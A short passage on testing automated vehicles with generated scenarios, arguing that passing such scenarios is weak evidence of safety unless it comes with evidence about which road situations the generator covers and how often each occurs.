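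A generated failure that meets these conditions gives the manufacturer a fault to repair and retest. Passing a set of generated scenarios is only weak evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. That risk depends on how likely and how severe the remaining failures are, so the manufacturer would also need evidence of which situations the generator covers and how often each occurs on the road.
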